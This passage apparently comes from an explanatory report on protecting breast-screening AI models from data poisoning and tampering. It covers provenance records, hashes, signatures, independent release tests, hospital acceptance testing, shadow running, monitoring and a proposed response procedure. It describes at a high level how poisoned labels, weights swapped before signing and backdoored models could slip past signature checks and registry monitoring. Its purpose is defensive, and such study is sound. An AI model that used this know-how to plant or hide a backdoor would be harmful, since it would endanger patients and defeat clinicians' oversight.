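The UK has no equivalent of Article 15. The Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces, contain general safety requirements but nothing specific on poisoning. The government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) does cover it. Its provisions include protecting training data, documenting where the data came from and publishing hashes of model components. Great Britain accepts many devices that have passed the EU's assessment, so a vendor that sells in both markets may follow the EU rules in both.

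### Provenance records and restricted access

The laws leave most of the engineering to the vendor. A sensible first measure is a provenance record for every training image, showing which hospital it came from, when it arrived, what evidence supports its label and who, if anyone, later changed the label. For each model version, the vendor would also record the exact list of images, the training code, libraries, settings and starting weights.

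Hashes make it hard to falsify such a record unnoticed. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method produces 64 characters whether the file is a single label or a model with millions of weights, and changing even one weight produces a different hash. If a vendor stores a hash of each image and label on arrival, it can recalculate the hashes before training and find anything that has changed. The stored hashes also need protection, because someone who could edit both the data and the hashes could make them match.

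A hash cannot show that a label was correct. If someone at the hospital changed the diagnosis before the vendor received it, the vendor would preserve the false version. The provenance record is still useful, because once the vendor knows that 250 images from one hospital are bad, it can look up every model version trained on them and decide which hospitals to warn.

Restricting access makes tampering harder. The FDA recommends the principle of least privilege, which gives people and programs only the access they need for their task. At a vendor, staff who correct labels could not start a training run, staff who train models could not release them, and any change to an accepted label would need a second person's approval. A dishonest employee would therefore need a colleague's help or password. The company also has to log these actions on a separate system, or an intruder could delete the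 evidence along with the original file.

### What a valid signature proves

A digital signature lets a hospital check that a file came from the vendor and has not changed since. The vendor calculates the hash of the finished release and signs it with a secret key. The installation program calculates the hash of the file it has received and checks it against the signature with a public key, which anyone may have:

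signature = Sign(secret key, hash of the released file)

valid = Verify(public key, hash of the received file, signature)

If someone changes even one weight in transit, the hash of the received file will not match the signed hash, and the check fails. Publishing a hash on the download page offers less protection than a signature, because an attacker who can replace the file there can probably replace the hash too. The attacker would need the vendor's secret key to produce a valid signature.

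The FDA recommends that devices refuse any update without a valid signature and check the software again before running it. It also warns against relying on a cyclic redundancy check, because this simple checksum is designed to detect accidental errors and does not protect against deliberate changes.

A signature does not show that a model was trained on good data. The signing program processes the model as a string of numbers, so it would sign a poisoned model the same way it signs a good one. The FDA makes a similar distinction for data that a device receives: "Cryptographic authentication schemes verify data integrity, but do not verify data validity." The table applies this distinction to five hypothetical attacks.

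| What the attacker does | Result of the signature check | What could reveal the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifies labels before training | Valid | Checks against pathology reports |
| Replaces the weights after training but before signing | Valid | Comparison with a hash recorded when training ended |
| Alters the file on the download server | Invalid | The signature check itself |
| Steals the secret key and signs an altered model | Valid | Comparison with the vendor's protected list of releases |
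| Alters the installed model at a hospital | Invalid, if the software repeats the check | A check each time the software starts |

An attack of the kind described in the second row has happened outside medicine. In 2020 investigators discovered that intruders had broken into the systems of SolarWinds, a US company that makes network management software, and added malicious code to its updates before the company signed them. Customers' computers accepted the updates because the signature was genuine. SolarWinds estimated that up to 18,000 customers had installed an affected version.

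A mammography vendor should protect the model between training and signing as carefully as it protects the signing key. It can record the model's hash as soon as training ends, store the hash where the release team cannot edit it, and refuse to sign any file whose hash does not match.

### Independent release tests

A release test is more convincing when the people who run it did not train the model. They need their own copy of the reference set, which the training team cannot access. The FDA similarly recommends that vendors report how independent their penetration testers were from the developers.

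The testers could also repeat the training on a separate computer, using the recorded data, code and starting weights. The two sets of weights might not match exactly, because graphics processors can round differently from one run to the next. The testers would therefore have to compare the models' scores instead of their hashes. A large difference on one group of mammograms could mean that someone had replaced the first model after training. If the recorded data were poisoned, however, both models would learn the same error and the comparison would not reveal it. Repeating the training also takes as much computing as the original run, so a vendor might do it only for major releases.

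Vendors can also release an update to a few hospitals first. At an average of 3,000 examinations a year per site, ten sites would read about 2,500 in a month. That is enough to expose a failure like the one in Scotland, where the AI's recall rate roughly tripled, but far too few to reveal a model that misses one cancer in ten. About 15 of the 2,500 women would have a detectable cancer, and the model would miss one or two of them. A staged release therefore limits the number of women affected by a tampered update, but a month without an obvious failure is little evidence that the update is sound.

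### Returning to an earlier version

If a vendor discovers that an update is corrupt, hospitals need a quick way back to the previous version, but security rules can hinder this. The FDA advises vendors to block downgrades unless safety requires them, because an attacker could otherwise reinstall an old version with known weaknesses. It suggests that the vendor sign an authorisation for each exception, and it recommends logging the downgrade. Vendors should prepare and rehearse this procedure, because the staff carrying it out may be dealing with a break-in at the same time.

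A hospital that restores an old version of the model must also restore that version's decision threshold, because with the new version's threshold the old model could flag far too many women or far too few. The vendor therefore has to keep each model together with its settings and the software it ran on. The FDA similarly recommends preserving the complete environment in which the vendor built and tested the original product.

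Going back to an earlier version protects only the women screened afterwards, and it might not protect them if that version contains the same backdoor. If hospitals that together perform a million examinations a year used a corrupt update for six weeks, it would score about 115,000 examinations. The vendor would have to tell each hospital which examinations were affected, which it can do only if the software stored the model version with every score.

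### What do mammography vendors publish about their security?

Vendors send much of their security documentation to regulators. The FDA recommends that submissions include threat models, penetration test reports and plans for handling weaknesses, but the public record of a clearance is only a summary. A vendor may therefore have excellent controls that nobody outside the company and the FDA can read about.

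The summaries described earlier document how Lunit, ScreenPoint and Therapixel tested the accuracy of their products, and the one for MammoScreen 4 also explains how an update reaches customers and how a hospital can decline it. Therapixel's documented separation of training and test sources would limit some poisoning attacks, although the company may have adopted it only to get unbiased test results. The summaries do not establish how well any of the three companies protects its training computers or its signing key, and the tests they report did not measure resistance to poisoning.

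Marketing claims are weaker evidence, even when they are true. Lunit's count of its screening sites shows only how widely hospitals use its products. The words "FDA cleared" in an advertisement do not show that the copy on a hospital's computer matches the version the FDA cleared. A certificate for ISO 27001, a common information security standard, shows that an auditor examined the company's security management within a stated scope. That scope might not include the place where the company trains its models, and the certificate does not mean that anyone looked for poisoned data.

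Customers can often get more information than the public. The FDA recommends that vendors give users a component list, instructions for secure configuration and an explanation of how to recognise an authorised update. It also mentions the Manufacturer Disclosure Statement for Medical Device Security, a standard form on which a vendor describes a product's security features. A hospital could learn a good deal about the installed software from these documents. To learn about the training data, it would have to ask for the provenance records or an independent report on them. None of the US rules and final guidance described here requires the vendor to provide either.

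## What do hospitals check before and after installing a model?

A hospital usually cannot inspect how a vendor trained its model, so it has to check how the model behaves on the hospital's own patients. This section follows a hypothetical screening unit that buys an AI product for triage and later receives an update. The unit screens 20,000 women a year and finds cancer in about 120 of them.

| Step | Who does it | Record it leaves | Tampering it could reveal | Tampering it would miss |
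|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing questions | Buyers, IT security staff, a radiologist | The vendor's answers and the contract | None directly, though missing provenance records are a warning | Changes the vendor does not know about |
| Test on past cases | Radiologists, a medical physicist or data scientist | Case list, model version, scores | A broad loss of accuracy, or a large loss in one group | A backdoor whose trigger is not in the cases |
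| Threshold setting | The same staff, often with the vendor | Threshold, cases used, date | Scores far from those the vendor reported | Low scores for a few cancers |
| Hidden running | Radiologists and IT staff | AI and human results for each woman | Missed cancers that the readers find | Rare triggers, and cancers nobody finds |
| Approval | A governance group | A decision naming the exact version | A swapped file, if staff compare hashes | Anything already in the tested file |
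| Monitoring | Radiologists and IT staff | Weekly scores, overrides, access logs | Later changes to the model or settings | Small losses of cancers |
| Withdrawal | A person named in advance | Time, reason, preserved files | Nothing new, but it saves the evidence | Whatever nobody has noticed |

### Questions before buying

A vendor has the most reason to answer awkward questions before the hospital signs the contract. The useful ones include:

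- Which hospitals and X-ray machines did the training and test images come from?
- Did anyone outside the training team test this version?
- Does the software store the model version and threshold with every score?
- How much notice does the hospital get of an update, and can it refuse or reverse one?
- Who at the vendor can log in to the installed system?

*ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026), a guide for hospital administrators, recommends keeping a version history and agreeing with the vendor on how it will announce updates.

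The American College of Radiology, the main US organisation of radiologists, recognises hospitals for good practice with imaging AI through a programme called ARCH-AI. According to the programme's *Site Attestation Information*, recognised hospitals have a mandatory checkpoint with their "Cybersecurity and/or Compliance teams" before a model goes into use. Because of the "and/or", a hospital could meet this criterion without a security specialist looking at the software.

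### Testing on past cases

In local acceptance testing, a hospital checks that a model meets its expectations before relying on it. The *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, from the American College of Radiology and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, recommends that local experts agree on the pass marks before they see any results. The pass marks should suit the hospital's patients and the subgroups among them. The hospital can run the test on a separate system or after releasing the model to a few users. If tampering is a concern, a separate system is safer because any harmful code would be further from patients' records.

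A hospital can test the model quickly on past cases because it already knows which women had cancer. Suppose the vendor reports that the model flags 91% of cancers. Of the hospital's 120 cancer cases from the past year, the model should flag about 109, with a standard deviation of about 3. If tampering made it miss one in ten of the cancers it would normally flag, it would flag only about 98. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, and the hospital could find it in days, whereas a fall in the number of cancers found at screening could take more than three years to become clear.

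A low count of detected cancers would not prove tampering, since the model may work poorly with the unit's X-ray machines. The test should also include some interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening. A test of only cancers that radiologists found doesn't measure how well the model detects the ones they overlook, and detecting those is a main reason for buying the software.

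The unit then chooses a threshold using some of the cases and checks it on the rest. A change that lowered every score by the same amount could go unnoticed, because staff would choose a lower threshold and the flag rate would look normal. That change alone would not harm any woman. But a local threshold far from the vendor's needs an explanation, as it did in Scotland, where the X-ray machines were the cause. If the vendor helps to set the threshold, the unit should not share the cases used to check it.

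### Running the AI without showing its results

In silent mode, also called shadow mode, the AI scores current mammograms while radiologists read them as usual, without seeing the scores. This tests the whole live connection, from the X-ray machine to the stored result, without affecting patients' care.

A breast screening unit in Derby and Burton, one of 14 UK sites in an evaluation project, tested an AI model between December 2023 and March 2024. AuntMinnieEurope reports that the team first used more than 23,000 past cases to set and test thresholds. The AI then scored 9,547 current cases in the background, and radiologists reviewed those where its result differed from theirs.

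| Result | AI | Human readers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of women recalled | 13.6% | 3.2% after discussion, usually 5% to 5.5% before it |
| Cases only this side flagged, and reviewed | 1,135 | 139 |
| Cancers found among those cases | 0 | 8 |

The reviewers recalled one woman from the 1,135 cases that only the AI had flagged, and her further tests were normal. The AI missed eight of the 91 cancers the readers had found (8.8%), and both readers had flagged seven of those eight. The radiologists called the software "unreliable and not safe to be used in clinical practice".

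The high recall rate supports their reluctance, but the missed cancers are weaker evidence. The count included only cancers that the human readers had found, so the readers could not have missed any by this measure. A fairer comparison would also count interval cancers. In the Scottish study, the AI missed a similar share of screen-detected cancers, and a single human reader missed more.

The Derby result also gives an idea of how well hidden running could expose tampering. A model that normally misses 9% of the cancers that readers find would miss about 8 of 91. If tampering hid a tenth of the cancers it would normally catch, it would miss about 16 or 17. At the hypothetical unit, with 120 cancers a year, the difference would reach two standard deviations after about 40 cancers, or four months, provided the unit knew the normal miss rate from its test on past cases.

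Hospitals need not reject a model when hidden running reveals a fault. The University of Glasgow's *Can AI support breast cancer screening?* reports that the Scottish team found and corrected the fault on past images, then went on to the GEMINI study in Grampian. In that study, the AI led to 11 additional cancer diagnoses, an increase of 10.4%.

### Approval and monitoring

The American College of Radiology recommends that a governance group decide whether to use a model, and that the group include at least one doctor who will use the software. One College document, ARCH-AI, also includes the clinical champion, the person who asks for the product, but the College's practice parameter excludes the champion to avoid a conflict of interest. Excluding the champion is also better for security because it prevents one enthusiastic or dishonest employee from both proposing and approving a model.

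In its decision, the group should identify the exact file that passed the tests. The College's recommended inventory includes the version, the date it went into use and the test results, but no hash. The hospital could not tell from a version number alone whether someone had replaced the file between testing and installation. If the hospital has no access to the file, it can ask the vendor for a screen or report that shows the hash of the running model.

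After installation, the unit can repeat a small test every week, much as staff check an X-ray machine by imaging the same test object. Staff run perhaps 20 stored mammograms through the software and compare the scores with those recorded at approval. An unchanged model should give the same scores, apart from small rounding differences. A larger difference would point to a new model, new settings or a fault in the connection. The test takes little staff time, but it would miss tampering that doesn't affect the scores for those 20 images or that was already present at approval.

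The College also runs Assess-AI, a national registry that monitors AI in use. Hospitals send it the AI's results and the radiologists' reports without patients' names. According to Coombs and colleagues, a language model extracts the diagnosis from each report, and the registry calculates how often the AI and the radiologist agreed. Hospitals can compare their figures with those of others and examine individual cases where the two disagreed. If the agreement rate fell at one hospital but stayed steady at others using the same version, that hospital would have reason to look for a local cause.

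Assess-AI would currently be of limited help with mammography. The American College of Radiology's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026) lists uses that include breast density but not breast cancer detection. Agreement between the AI and the radiologist's report is also a poor measure if the radiologist sees the AI's score first. If a tampered model gives a tumour a low score and the radiologist follows it, the two agree and the registry counts the missed cancer as a success.

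The hospital also has to decide in advance when to stop using a model. The College announced that its guidance covers "stop rules", but the practice parameter contains none. It makes the governance group responsible for retiring models and leaves the details to the hospital. A usable rule would name someone who can switch the AI off on any working day and list the findings that require doing so, such as a changed score in the weekly test.

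### When an update arrives

An update replaces the model that passed all these tests. The College's practice parameter recommends that vendors tell customers before releasing a new version, but its section on acceptance testing covers only a model's "initial" performance and does not explicitly recommend a new test after an update. Coombs and colleagues do expect staff to spend extra time on monitoring when a version changes.

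The screening unit can run the same past cases through the old and new versions of a model. If the old version flagged 109 of 120 cancers and the new one has been tampered with to miss a tenth of those, about 11 will drop below the threshold, and radiologists can review each one. Losing one or two faint tumours that had scored near the threshold would not be surprising, but losing 11, including large, obvious ones, would be a reason to refuse the update.

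This comparison should fit into the two weeks' notice that Therapixel gives its MammoScreen customers, but four months of running the new version in the background would not. The unit could decline the update at first, or ask the vendor to run the new version in the background while the old one stays in use. If the update also fixes a security flaw, either choice would leave that flaw in place for longer.

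### Which of these steps are compulsory?

| | Practice parameter | ARCH-AI criteria | Coombs and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on local data | Yes, before or during limited use | Yes, before long-term use | Yes, before any routine use |
| Security check | Follow the hospital's own rules | Checkpoint with security or compliance staff | Coordinate with security and compliance staff |
| Monitoring | Yes | Yes, and registration with Assess-AI | Yes, with limits that trigger a review |
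| Pause or return to an old version | Not described | Not described | Policies should define how |
| Test for tampering | None named | None named | None named |

Hospitals are not legally required to follow this guidance. The American College of Radiology describes its practice parameter as an educational tool that does not set a legal standard of care. Its ARCH-AI recognition program is voluntary, and hospitals gain recognition by attesting that they meet the criteria.

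The American College of Radiology says it launched ARCH-AI in 2024 and recognised the first hospitals outside the US in 2026. Its descriptions of the programme do not give the number of recognised hospitals. Even a full count would rely on hospitals' own statements that they follow the criteria, rather than on audits. It is therefore unclear what share of hospitals test a mammography model on their own cases or retest it after an update.

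The UK is stricter about whether to use AI at all. The UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers, does not recommend AI in the NHS breast screening programme because it considers the evidence insufficient. Units therefore use it in trials and evaluations. NHS organisations in England that install health software must also follow the clinical safety standard DCB0160, which requires a clinical safety officer to oversee a hazard log and a written safety case. The standard covers risks to patients from health software in general, so a unit worried about tampering would have to add it to the log itself.

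### Small sites

A site that screens 3,000 women a year finds about 18 cancers. A model that flags 91% of cancers should flag about 16 of them, and a tampered model that suppresses the flag on a tenth of those would flag about 15, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. With four years of past cases, the site would have 72 cancers and the gap between the models would be about two and a half standard deviations, but older images may come from machines the site no longer uses.

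Sites with the same product and machines could pool their cases, or one large hospital could test each version for its neighbours. A small site would then only have to confirm that its file and threshold match those tested, and run the weekly test. Until someone has tested a new version, the site can keep the old one or have two radiologists read every examination. A site with neither a partner nor enough radiologists would depend almost entirely on the vendor.

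### The EDITH trial

The UK's EDITH trial will give the best comparison of AI products in everyday screening. The researchers randomly assign one product to each centre, and every centre runs all three reading pathways, so its AI results can be compared with its own ordinary double reading.

The number of AI products in the trial appears to have fallen. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported a plan for five, but Sian Taylor-Phillips, one of the trial's leaders, told LBC that the team had tested four for accuracy. The trial was due to start in autumn 2025 but was delayed. Its registration lists 21 centres, including Derby and Burton, and gives planned recruitment dates for women of May 2026 to November 2028. Recruitment began in Cambridge, and NHS England expects it to take three years.

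The main results may not distinguish well between the products. If four products each covered a quarter of the 660,000 women, each product would have about 55,000 women in each pathway. At 8 cancers per 1,000 women, each group would have 440 cancers, and the difference between two groups' rates would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.5 per 1,000. A product could therefore reach the trial's target of one extra cancer per 1,000 and still not be clearly better than double reading. With all products combined, the standard deviation would be only about 0.27 per 1,000.

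A smaller study within the trial should compare the products better. Near the end of the trial, the researchers will run the participating vendors' systems on its mammograms and compare their accuracy by X-ray machine, age, ethnicity and breast density. This could show whether one product or several have a weakness like the one on Philips images in Switzerland. It could also expose a product that misses cancers the others find, whether because of tampering or an ordinary fault. But the study will take place years after the first women are screened, so it cannot replace monitoring.

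The trial's ISRCTN entry lists outcomes including how often the AI fails to process an examination, how often cases go to arbitration, and how readers behave with different products and thresholds, but none on tampering. The trial team plans to develop a method for monitoring AI after a national introduction, which could sensibly include version records and repeated tests on a fixed set of images.

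### Responding to suspected tampering

The College's documents do not set out a procedure for a tampered model. The following one is a proposal, for a unit whose weekly test suddenly gives different scores:

1. **Stop using the scores.** Two radiologists read every examination again, without seeing the AI's output. If triage had reduced reading to an average of 1.1 readings per woman, the unit would need about 350 more readings a week, so it should arrange in advance where the extra readers would come from.
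2. **Preserve the evidence.** IT staff disconnect the AI system from the network and copy the model file, settings, access logs and stored scores. Nobody should reinstall the software first, because that could destroy the only copy of the altered model.
3. **Tell others.** The unit informs the vendor, the national screening programme and the regulator, which is the FDA in the US and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency in the UK. Other hospitals can then check whether they have the same file.
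4. **List the examinations.** The list starts on the day the suspect version was installed, or on the last day the weekly test was normal if the logs support a later date. It includes every examination scored since then.
5. **Reread the images.** Radiologists who do not know the AI's scores read them again, starting with women who had a low score and only one human reader.
6. **Recall and inform the women.** Those with a suspicious finding come first.

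Step 5 could be a large job. If the version had been in use for a year, about 18,000 of the unit's 20,000 examinations would have had only one reader. Under the earlier assumptions, in which tampering affects one cancer in ten and the reader trusts the scores too much, about five women would have had a cancer missed because of the tampering. Running all the images through a clean version would be a quick way to decide which to read first, but the results should not be used to leave any out, because a clean version misses some cancers too.

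Rereading will also find cancers that the first reader would have missed even without the tampering. To estimate how many, the unit could mix in examinations from before the installation without telling the readers. If they find one overlooked cancer per 1,000 examinations in both the older and the suspect groups, the tampering probably did little harm.

### The invitation failure of 2018

England has carried out a large look-back in breast screening, though it involved neither tampering nor an image-reading model. On 2 May 2018 the Health Secretary told Parliament that a fault in a computer algorithm had left women aged 68 to 71 without an invitation to their final screening. The official estimate of the number affected then fell from 450,000 to 174,000 and later to 122,000 (National Audit Office, 2019). The Independent Breast Screening Review (2018) put the number much lower still.

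| Number of women | What it counted |
|---|---|
| About 206,000 | First estimate given to ministers, from about 30% of screening centres |
| 450,000 | The highest possible number, including women who had moved or died |
| About 196,000 | Women the authorities contacted |
| About 122,000 | Those left after removing about 74,000 contacted by mistake |
| About 5,000 | Women who should have had another invitation and did not |

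The algorithm had worked as designed. The screening system selected women by their year of birth, and the other 117,000 or so had received their last invitation in the year they turned 68. They had missed an invitation only according to a November 2013 document, which promised screening until the age of 71. Nobody had changed the system to match the document, and the review concluded that the wording was probably a mistake. Officials also applied the document to women whose last screening was due before it existed. The review estimated that about 129,000 of the 196,000 women were wrongly told that they might have missed a screening.

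A local unit noticed in March 2017, well before the public announcement, that the algorithm ignored the month of birth. Public Health England, the agency that led the response, declared an incident in January 2018 but took two months to inform ministers. NHS Digital, which held the data, did not join the main response group until mid-April. Screening units learned of the incident on the day of the public announcement and received their lists of affected women at different times over at least two weeks.

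A hospital with a tampered model could make the same mistake with the word "affected". In the example above, it could mean the 20,000 women scored by the suspect version, the 18,000 who had only one human reader, or the roughly five whose cancer was missed. The hospital should define the word and have the people who run the software and the reading rooms check the definition before it announces a number. In its response to the *Independent Breast Screening Review*, the UK government accepted all the recommendations, including earlier warning for screening units and a role in any investigation for those responsible for the IT systems.

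The women in 2018 needed a new mammogram to get an answer. After AI tampering, the images would already be in the archive, so radiologists could start rereading them the same day. Most women could then learn in a single letter that a faulty version had scored their mammogram and that two radiologists had since found nothing suspicious.
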